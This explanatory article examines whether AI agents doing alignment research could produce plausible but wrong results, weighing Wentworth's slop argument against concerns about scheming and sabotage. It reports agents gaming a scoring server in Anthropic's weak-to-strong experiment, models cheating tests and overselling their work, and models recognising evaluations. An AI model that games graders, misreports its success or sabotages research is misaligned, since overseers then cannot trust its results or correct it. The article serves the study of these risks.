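# Undetected errors in automated alignment research

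## What is delegated alignment research, and what would count as an undetected failure?

Alignment research is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and to find out whether they do. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI described the aim as making artificial general intelligence "aligned with human values" and having it follow human intent. Much of the daily work is ordinary machine learning, such as training models, writing code and running experiments. It is distinctive because developers want to learn from it how a new and more capable system will behave once it has real power, such as unrestricted access to a company's computers or a part in building its own successor. The worst answer is that the system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

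Nobody can safely test alignment directly, because that would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what it does, which is what the research exists to prevent. Researchers instead use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for alignment, such as a score on an honesty test, a probe that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception, or an experiment on a "model organism" (a model deliberately trained to misbehave). Someone then has to judge what the result implies about the real system. Capabilities researchers mostly avoid this problem because a benchmark score is fairly close to what they want, so they can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

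In delegated alignment research, AI agents do a substantial part of the work, anything from running experiments to judging results. AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor.

### The delegation plan

In 2022, before any AI system could carry out such a plan, OpenAI said its goal was to build one aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems". Jan Leike, then on the company's alignment team, argued the same year that people only need to build a system that is good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to be allowed to do it, and that this system can then help them work out how to align a superintelligence. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it would work faster and in many copies. Leike also relied on the claim that judging an alignment idea is often easier than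 coming up with one. Much of the later dispute is about whether that is true.

Episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023) describes the "Superalignment" team that OpenAI formed in 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve alignment for superintelligent AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the general strategy in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and would then have its help. Carlsmith distinguishes this milestone from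 handoff, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the research's safety or quality, since a developer could have excellent automated researchers and still check their work.

On the Alignment Forum, a commenter replying to Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* welcomed the idea of getting alignment help from early AI systems but already saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail".

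Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, turned the plan into a simple model so that they could ask where it breaks. The authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. They treat AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before, and the plan then runs like this:

1. Developers begin with Agent 0, which they have good reason to think is not scheming.
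2. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align the next system, Agent N+1.
3. From all this research the programme draws an overall safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).
4. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.

The overall safety assessment is the product that matters. It can be a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), a risk report, or one person's considered judgement. For the plan to work, the assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that of all the systems assessed as 99% likely to be safe, about 99% should turn out to be safe. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research itself, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well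 enough to assess Agent N+2.

The structure resembles a proof by induction, with a trustworthy Agent 0 as the base case. The hope is that each gap in capability stays small enough for Agent N to do whatever extra research Agent N+1 requires. Humans do less of the work over time. In the sketch by Bowkis and colleagues, agents at first tune methods against metrics that humans chose, generate test environments and monitor other models, while humans set the direction and write the overall assessment. Later, agents invent the metrics and the research programmes and increasingly write the overall assessment as well, while humans mostly read reports on the work.

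### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

How far a developer can trust delegated research depends on the kind of task it delegates. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code that has to pass a sound test, have clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

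A task is fuzzy if nobody can write down the exact rule for doing it. People still get some fuzzy tasks right at a glance, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Examples are deciding how much an honesty score reveals about a model's behaviour in the world and combining a hundred partly overlapping results into one probability.

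In an experiment from April 2026, Anthropic delegated a well-defined research problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Each copy had a workspace, access to a shared forum and a server that scored its ideas. The problem was "weak-to-strong supervision", in which a weak model teaches a stronger one and the experimenters measure how much of its ability the strong model keeps despite the poor teaching. A score of 0 means that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it could. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

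That result is impressive, but it comes from a proxy in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors and a strong model for a future superhuman AI. Both were small open models. The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics problems (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, which it thought might reflect the limits of an early trial. Anthropic had picked the problem because it came with a single objective score, and said that most alignment problems are not so neat.

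Many jobs include both kinds of task. An agent assigned to attack a model and report its weaknesses has to decide which bad behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, whether an odd transcript counts as misbehaviour, and what to put in the summary. A developer who believes it has delegated only crisp work may have delegated many small judgements too.

### How much developers delegate now

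Anthropic's own figures suggest that its delegation of AI research in general has grown very quickly during 2026. The company introduced an "R&D Automation Index" in September. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from start to finish on a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, which means doing large chunks under close human direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any measured area. Around 30,000 agents run on the company's main internal platform at any moment.

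Anthropic reported these numbers about itself and used its own models to produce them. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff and models carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

In early September, OpenAI posted an update on its own efforts to automate research. In the same post, it said it had paused some training after its models hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and alignment is explicitly part of the job. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes the aim as progress "on deep learning and alignment".

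Anthropic's 26% covers all AI research and does not separate out alignment. The closest thing to a breakdown is Raj's report that, in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the computing power for the AI-driven part. This suggests that safety researchers may delegate at least as much work to AI as their colleagues do. But the data cover only one week, and Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort on safety.

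Newer evidence from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, supports the general picture. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its findings on 5 November. According to the Indian Express's summary, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI accounts for most of the speed-up, and human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as assistants. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate deserves little weight because it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys of this sort, as METR (2026) noted in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report.

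Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback in a reply that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but he defended the redactions, saying the details would help others go faster.

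Anthropic and METR also differed on whether Anthropic's models had reached a warning line that the company set for itself. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) explains the line as the point where AI speeds research up enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic did not believe that its models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the line. Well-informed people thus disagreed even about the pace of research, which sounds measurable, and it is much harder to judge whether a model is scheming.

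On the scale that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, all of this belongs to the early stage.

### Three ways the plan can fail

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish undetected error from sabotage and from failure to find any solution. The three differ partly in what goes wrong and partly in what people believe afterwards.

Sabotage requires a schemer, meaning an AI with a hidden objective. If the developers were wrong to believe that Agent 0 has no such objective, it can deliberately corrupt the research on Agent 1. Carlsmith adds that it could secretly withhold good research it was capable of doing.

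Alternatively, humans and agents all work honestly but find no way to align Agent N+1, and they know they have failed. Developers can respond by holding the system back or trying another route, and the failed research is itself evidence of danger.

When an error goes undetected, the developers believe they have succeeded. The research looks compelling and passes review, and the overall assessment is favourable, but Agent N+1 is misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues expect this mainly because agents learn from human approval, which is a poor guide to correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks.

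Suppose Agent N has to find out whether a new training method makes Agent N+1 honest. It writes 2,000 questions that give Agent N+1 a reason to lie, and Agent N+1 tells the truth on 99% of them. A human researcher reads the code, finds no bug, reruns the test and gets 99% again. Another copy of Agent N writes new questions in the same style and gets 98%. Agent N concludes that the method works. However, the questions all share a tidy format that never appears in real use, and Agent N+1 has learned that text in this format comes from evaluators, so the test measures whether it recognises an evaluation. The conclusion is false, even though Agent N hid nothing, the figures are accurate and the replication succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues mention a similar but cruder mistake, in which an agent might save an evaluation under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read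 it.

A reviewer who sees only the finished result might not be able to tell an error from sabotage. The two differ in intent, and the boundary between them depends on the definition used. Bowkis and colleagues do not count isolated misbehaviour as scheming. Under their definition, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose) therefore counts as an error as long as the agent has no longer-term covert plan. Someone who regards any knowing deception as sabotage would classify the same incidents differently and find fewer errors.

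Over the long run, undetected errors can also lead to sabotage. One undetected error in the assessment of Agent N+1 is enough to let a schemer into the workforce, where it could sabotage the research on Agent N+2.

An undetected error is a mistake in a research result that survives whatever review it gets, and that people go on to rely on as if the result were sound. A bug that a colleague finds the following week doesn't count, because finding such bugs is a normal part of research. "Slop", a common word in this debate, means output that looks competent at first glance but does not do what it claims. Much slop is caught on closer inspection, and it becomes an undetected error only if it gets through review and into use. Undetected errors also vary in how much harm they do. One that makes a safe model look dangerous wastes time and money, and one that overstates the safety of a model that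 is in fact safe does no immediate harm. An error can be catastrophic only if it falsely reassures people about a misaligned system.

The mistake can be in how results are combined rather than in any single result. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that Agent N+1 is safe, without understating their uncertainty, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Anyone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, because if the theory is wrong, all ten fail together. Checking the papers one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

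Undetected errors are hard to study because nobody has noticed them. Researchers can look back at results that were trusted and later overturned, or they can plant errors on purpose and count how many the reviewers find. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short post about a paper on the risks of delegating alignment research to AI, proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they catch the flaws. If they miss fairly simple flaws, there is little reason to expect them to catch subtle ones. The post's author now thinks the experiment mostly does not work as first designed, though a similar one might.

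## Why might plausible but wrong research be a greater danger than sabotage?

Much of the case for worrying more about error than about sabotage comes from John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticizes AI control, a branch of safety research that looks for ways to use powerful AI systems without disaster even if they are scheming. He thinks scheming by early systems accounts for a fairly small part of the danger from AI. If he is right, even complete success against scheming by these systems would leave most of the danger.

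### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth simplifies the future to two stages. "Early transformative AI" is roughly as capable as a human and useful enough to speed up research dramatically. Superintelligence comes later and is far stronger. The argument then runs like this:

1. Early transformative AI is mostly not what kills people. The great danger is superintelligence, which Wentworth expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves some hard technical problems before anyone builds it.
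2. Humans have no idea how to solve those problems, so the hope is that early AI will do it for them. That makes solving alignment for stronger systems the main thing early AI has to get right.
3. When the alignment team asks for a solution, the early AI produces slop.
4. Nobody can safely check the solution by trying it out on a superintelligence.
5. The team is badly placed to spot the flaw, since all its experience is with near-term AI.
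6. The company therefore believes it has solved the problem, acts on the non-solution, and finds out too late or never.

Nobody is scheming in this scenario, yet Wentworth calls it the median path to human extinction in his simplified model. He says it is roughly an extrapolation of how the major AI companies behave today.

It is hard to dispute the premise that testing a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous. The premise about plausible but wrong research needs more support, because a company deciding whether to build a superintelligence would presumably review the plan more than once.

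A commenter who develops safety evaluations objected to the second premise, arguing that early AI only has to help build successors that are at least as trustworthy as humans. In the commenter's view, this is notably easier than solving alignment for superintelligence, and the successors can continue the work. Wentworth had already answered this in the post, arguing that however many generations come in between, one of them eventually has to solve the hard problem, and each earlier generation has to make sure the next one actually does that work, as well as making it harmless. Smaller steps, as in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues model, make each piece of research easier, but they also require more assessments, each of which could be wrong.

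### How a research team could fool itself

Wentworth lists several variants of the story, some of which show how bad work could survive a closer look. In one, the early AI is sycophantic for the same reasons current models are. The alignment team has a favourite idea, and the AI mostly comes up with clever arguments that the idea will work. The team believes these arguments, but the idea fails.

In another variant, the researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal or to prove that it is sound. They accept the AI's arguments, which contain "subtle and lethal loopholes". Wentworth explains that an argument that sounds good to these particular researchers is much easier to find than a real solution, so a search will usually reach it first. As an illustration, suppose that for every proposal that works, twenty would convince the team and then fail. An AI that tries proposals in random order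 until one convinces the team will deliver a failure about 95% of the time, without any intention to mislead. Self-criticism will weed out some of the twenty, but not those whose flaws neither the AI nor the team can see.

Someone might also examine the early AI with good tools and conclude that it is not scheming. That may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the AI's research is good. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't reveal the errors, because the AI isn't lying. If a researcher designs a test to tell real solutions from plausible but wrong ones, Wentworth expects it to measure something other than what the researcher intended, as tends to happen in fields that nobody understands deeply.

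Wentworth's other variants have little to do with the quality of research. Company leaders might never ask for help with superintelligence, or might want the alignment team only for show. A large organisation might implement a dumbed-down version of a good solution. One commenter complained that these are failures of leadership, which no technical research could fix. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that managers and regulators cope much better with a field that experts understand well, such as electrical engineering.

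He may be right about that, but the complaint shows that two claims differ. Wentworth is adding up everything that could go wrong apart from scheming, including people ignoring good research or never commissioning any. His total doesn't establish the narrower claim that plausible but wrong research is more dangerous than sabotage.

Wentworth expects the same AI system to make real breakthroughs in fields where people can check the results and to produce slop in alignment. He was replying to another commenter, who asked whether people wouldn't notice how good the AIs were if they solved long-standing puzzles in physics and made surprising predictions that came true. Wentworth argues that human evaluators have predictable biases when checking is hard. An answer that plays to those biases can score higher than a good one, so training on the scores selects for slop. He points out that AI models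 already do their most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests, where checking is easiest. If he is right, successes in physics could do harm by giving people a reason to trust the same system's work on alignment.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human researchers make mistakes too, and Wentworth's story would go much the same way if a team of confused humans wrote the bad proposal. Delegating research to AI is a special worry only if AI errors are more likely than human ones to get past review. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this, though they conclude only that AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research. They set sabotage aside instead of comparing it with error, so their paper doesn't support the claim that error is the greater danger.

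The main reason is optimisation for approval. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, which tends to remove the mistakes that judges notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose a model's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training removes nine in ten of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The total falls from 100 to 28, but a reviewer who catches only obvious errors now finds 29% of all errors, down from 80%, so finding no errors in a report is weaker evidence than before that the report has none.

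In this example, 20 errors slip through, exactly as many as before. Delegation would make matters worse in absolute terms only if training did more than filter errors and also pushed models towards work that looks right but isn't. Ryan Greenblatt thinks this is already happening. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes a tendency he calls "apparent-success-seeking", in which a model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. When the discussion site LessWrong featured his post, its curation note restated the classic argument for expecting this. Training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On tasks where the grader can't, looking successful earns the same reward as being successful and takes less effort, so the model learns to look successful.

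Models oversell their work, and on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 by default tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, according to Anthropic figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Bowkis and colleagues also say that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today. It is reasonable to extrapolate from these errors to ones that reviewers can't catch, but examples of caught errors can't confirm that extrapolation.

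AI systems may also make alien mistakes, which no human researcher would make and reviewers therefore don't look for. The clearest example from Bowkis and colleagues, an evaluation saved under a revealing file name, is hypothetical. Their subtler example is based on the observation that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues. A model being tested might therefore recognise a test written by an AI from features of style that no human reviewer would think to check. It is still a conjecture that such mistakes are common in alignment research, or that reviewers miss them more often than familiar ones. Some strange mistakes are obvious once a person looks at them, and reviewers can add known kinds of mistake to their checklists.

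AI agents can plainly produce research faster than people. At the same error rate, more research means more errors, and reviewers with more reports to check are under pressure to spend less time on each. Anyone writing a safety assessment that draws on much more research also has to keep track of more connections between results. But people choose how much AI research to commission and how much of it to rely on, so volume is a danger only if they let it exceed what they can review.

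Those connections matter because AI agents may also make the same mistakes. Human researchers share biases and assumptions, but copies of one model also share weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model (a system that scores outputs during training) inherit its errors. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, for example, all nine researchers were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Bowkis and colleagues say only that this sharing may make AI research more correlated than human research, and they don't measure the difference.

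Finally, the solution to aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. It might need concepts that no human has, or rules of thumb that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. Human review could then fail completely, however much time reviewers had and however careful they were, whereas more careful review could help with the other four problems. This is pure conjecture for now, since nobody has such a solution to examine.

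### Putting numbers on the comparison

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* liked Wentworth's two-stage picture but wanted it to have numbers. Let p be the chance that early AI causes a catastrophe, and q the chance that superintelligence does so if humanity gets that far. The chance of surviving both stages is then

(1 − p)(1 − q).

The commenter set p at 10% and q at 99%, which makes the chance of survival 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter assumed that spending a billion dollars on AI control would halve p, raising the chance of survival to 0.95%, and that spending the same amount on alignment would cut q from 99% to 98%, doubling the chance of survival to 1.8%.

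The 10% figure is within the range that Wentworth finds sensible. He says he hears many researchers put the chance of doom between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think an early AI is to scheme successfully. He accepts that range for early scheming but argues that most of the danger lies elsewhere. The commenter's calculations seem to support him, since a dollar spent on the later stage buys far more. The commenter nevertheless concluded that society should spend billions on both, because both are very good value.

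The result depends heavily on q. If the second risk is only 20%, halving the first risk is worth more than a one-point cut in the second:

| | Survival if q = 99% | Survival if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 0.9% | 72% |
| Halve the first risk, from 10% to 5% | 0.95% | 76% |
| Cut the second risk by one percentage point | 1.8% | 72.9% |
| Double the odds of surviving the second stage | 1.8% | 80% |

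The ranking of these two options switches when q is 82%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone should put the later stage first, while someone who thinks the chance is one in five should put the earlier stage first.

The last row of the table complicates this. The commenter chose the original numbers on the assumption that each billion dollars roughly doubles the *odds* of surviving a stage. When q is 99%, doubling the odds cuts the risk by about one percentage point. When q is 20%, it cuts the risk to about 11%, and spending on the later stage is again the better choice. On this rule, the next billion is always better spent on the riskier stage. Even a fairly optimistic person could then agree with Wentworth's priorities if money is equally effective in both stages, though there is no strong reason to assume that it is.

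Another problem is that this model divides the danger by when the harm occurs, while the question here is what causes it. A scheming AI that corrupts alignment research may do no harm until the next system arrives, so its sabotage belongs in the second stage, along with honest mistakes. Reducing the first-stage risk is therefore not the same as preventing sabotage.

To compare sabotage with honest error, suppose that the next system is misaligned, and let s be the chance that the research agents assessing it are scheming. Assume, pessimistically, that scheming agents always produce a false all-clear. Let e be the chance that honest agents and their reviewers give a false all-clear by mistake. Sabotage then causes disaster with probability s, and error causes it with probability (1 − s)e. Error is the greater danger if e is larger than s/(1 − s).

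If s is 4%, error is the greater danger if honest research goes wrong in this way more than about 4% of the time. If s is 10%, that threshold rises to 11%, and if s is one third, it rises to 50%. If s is one half or more, error can't be the greater danger. Nobody has measured e for a real safety assessment. But someone who thinks early scheming is rare needs only a modest rate of honest failure to agree with Wentworth, while someone who thinks it is likely should probably disagree with him.

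### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of AI control, replied that Wentworth had given a reasonable account of control's limitations. But he was not convinced that control should therefore get less than, say, 20% of the effort on safety research. He thought that stopping early AIs from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, was "quite robustly good" for reducing risk, and that the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to ignore the problem. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, although most control work up to then had been about preventing sudden catastrophes.

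Shlegeris admitted that he had never justified a numerical estimate in detail. One reason is that the stages affect each other in complicated ways. For example, an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence they can't control when they would otherwise have held back. The two-stage model leaves this out because it treats q as fixed whatever happens in the first stage.

Shlegeris's view that a fifth of all safety researchers should work on scheming is compatible with Wentworth's view that error is the larger danger, and his reply doesn't argue that sabotage is worse. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that Shlegeris had not really argued against the core of his critique, and that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's main concern. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems. Shlegeris expects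 the opposite, and the two had not debated this disagreement.

Elsewhere in the comments, Shlegeris said that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AIs that produce it are also scheming. Wentworth didn't dispute this, but he thinks AIs are unlikely to scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main issue when slop starts to matter. He suggested that reading a model's written reasoning might still work well enough to catch schemers. Scheming might also not arise by default, or might fail because the AIs don't fully cooperate with one another. The critical systems might arrive before there are huge numbers of genius-level AIs, or the future might be too weird for anyone's present picture of scheming to apply. Wentworth thinks these possibilities together are far more probable than the standard scheming story, even if none is likely by itself.

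This list gives possibilities without probabilities. It shows many ways scheming could fail to be the main problem, but Shlegeris could make a list of his own. Wentworth's argument from current models is more persuasive. He says that if slop and scheming both continue at about the level he saw in those models, slop will be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment. That assumption is the argument's weak point, because a capable schemer would try to keep visible scheming low.

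Greenblatt has moved towards Wentworth's view without fully adopting it. In his post for Redwood Research, he sketches caricatures of where AI might be heading. In "Slopolis", even highly capable AIs produce work that looks good but is sloppy on tasks that are hard to check. In "Hackistan", AIs cheat blatantly, and people can often detect the cheating afterwards but struggle to eliminate it. In "Schemeria", the AIs have long-term misaligned goals and people have caught them acting on those goals, while in "Lurkville" the schemers hide and wait for a chance to act. If nobody ever catches them, Lurkville looks the same as "Easyland", where nothing much is wrong.

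In early 2025 Greenblatt thought the world might be heading for Hackistan. By April 2026 he thought Slopolis was more likely around the time AI fully automates AI research. He calls this worry pretty similar to Wentworth's, but he is more optimistic that some company employees will notice the problem and that it can be reduced. He would worry much more about schemers if developers gave models ways of thinking and remembering that people can't read, which he thinks will probably happen before full automation.

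In the comments, Greenblatt also roughly divided the risk by stage. He wrote that perhaps a third comes from schemers that appear before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and two thirds comes later, at levels of capability where people would ideally have handed over to AI already. The later share covers everything that goes wrong at that stage, which could include scheming by more advanced systems, so it is not an estimate of the danger from slop.

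People who agree that most of the danger comes later can still disagree about what to work on now. An employee of an AI company thought the field was putting too much effort into scheming compared with methods for supervising work that is hard to judge. Greenblatt disagreed, even though his own figures put more of the risk in handoff. He thinks it is significantly harder to do useful work on making handoff go well, so he would put perhaps one and a half times as much current effort into early schemers as into handoff. If effort should be proportional to the size of a risk multiplied by how easy it is to reduce, these numbers imply that he thinks early scheming is about three times as easy to reduce. That contradicts the assumption that a billion dollars goes equally far in both stages. The employee argued that there are many things to try on handoff and a narrower range of options against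 scheming.

### Would a capable AI know that its work was bad?

All of this assumes that error and sabotage are separate, which one commenter on Wentworth's post doubted. The commenter argued that an AI at least as good as them at alignment research should be well aware when it was producing slop, just as a writer paid by the word for work the client shreds unread would know the work was bad. An AI that chose arguments because they would satisfy the researchers would also have to think about the researchers' psychology, which to the commenter sounded much more like deception than error.

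Wentworth disagrees, giving the example of a very strong language model that has learned only to predict text. The right prompt would get it to write alignment research as good as the commenter's, but with another prompt it would write slop, because it would be accurately predicting what less competent people write. It would then have no particular reason to work out what a better researcher would say, so its ability to do good work need not affect the output.

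The example is convincing as far as it goes, but the AI agents that companies use for research have had much more training, much of it aimed at getting good ratings. The line is less clear in that case, which Wentworth also considers. Suppose most experts in a field believe a wrong answer and a few dissenters are right. A model might be able to tell that the dissenters are right and still give the standard answer, because it got good ratings during training for agreeing with the experts. Wentworth says that such a model "knows" (his quotation marks) the right answer in some sense. It would give the same wrong answer every time, with the argument that most experts would give.

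Such a model has misled its users about something it could have told them, but it has no hidden plan, so Bowkis and colleagues would not call it a schemer. Greenblatt says he would consider a human colleague "pathologically dishonest" for behaving as current models do in his work, but he doesn't believe the models are pursuing coherent misaligned goals or committing intentional sabotage. He suspects something closer to subconscious drives and motivated reasoning. A commenter on LessWrong thought this was too charitable, since the same behaviour would fit an AI that was trying as hard as it could to do whatever earned rewards in training.

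For reviewers, how a model responds to questions about its work may matter more. The company employee who debated with Greenblatt claimed in April 2026 that current AIs will generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed with that part, but was less sure that they never take strategic steps to cover mistakes up. If a model merely keeps quiet about a flaw it can recognise, a reviewer has a good chance of learning about it by asking, whereas a competent schemer would lie.

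An honest model that has made a mistake it can't recognise will say the work is fine. Wei Dai, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, suggested that this could be the more serious safety problem because it is harder to see. People notice when models don't really try, since it shows even on fairly easy tasks, and developers may well fix that. They could then be left with AIs that do their best on alignment but still can't reliably solve the hard problems. The solutions these AIs produce would look good to both the AIs and their human reviewers.

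## What errors do AI research agents make now, and who catches them?

Wei Dai worries about future AIs, but today's agents already do enough research for people to study their mistakes. The kinds of mistakes they make depend a lot on whether the task is scored.

### Gaming a score

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, against 23% for the human researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives details that make the comparison look less even. The humans tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede that unlimited submissions made their test set more like practice material, so the 97% is probably somewhat inflated.

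The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read the results. They also grouped the programs by the AI model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually right. Some agents trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next model.

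In the cleverest hack, an agent extracted answers from the scoring server. It picked the five test questions it was least sure of, changed its answer for one, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score went up. A higher score meant the new answer was correct.

The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, even though they had put a lot of effort into making the tasks hard to game. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

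Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, and that people will need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Neither account explains how Anthropic spotted each hack. Testing a method on data from a different source, a standard automatic check, would have missed some of them. A method that relies on a quirk of the original data should fail this test, but the agents' shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on the new data too.

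Legitimate methods did not always transfer either. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 when the researchers moved it from chat data to mathematics, but it worsened results on coding. The method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 gained only half a point. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. Someone who read only the summary would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had tested the highest-scoring method at production scale.

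### Fixing failures that have benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a stronger model and much better safeguards. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, one kind at a time. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor read the code and approved or rejected it. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks.

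On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which made it hard to score well by mastering one test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third got zero overall.

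| Failure | What counted as misbehaviour | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive the output | 60% |
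| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information inappropriately | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to pursue, so they treat Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, as the real test. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the baseline for almost every failure and conversation length. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results did not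 generalise.

This is good evidence that agents can make progress on problems that people already know how to measure. The comparison with human researchers is weaker, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' best method won on all seven, but it was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases its score upwards. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs and the human ideas averaged 20%, but according to Anthropic, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

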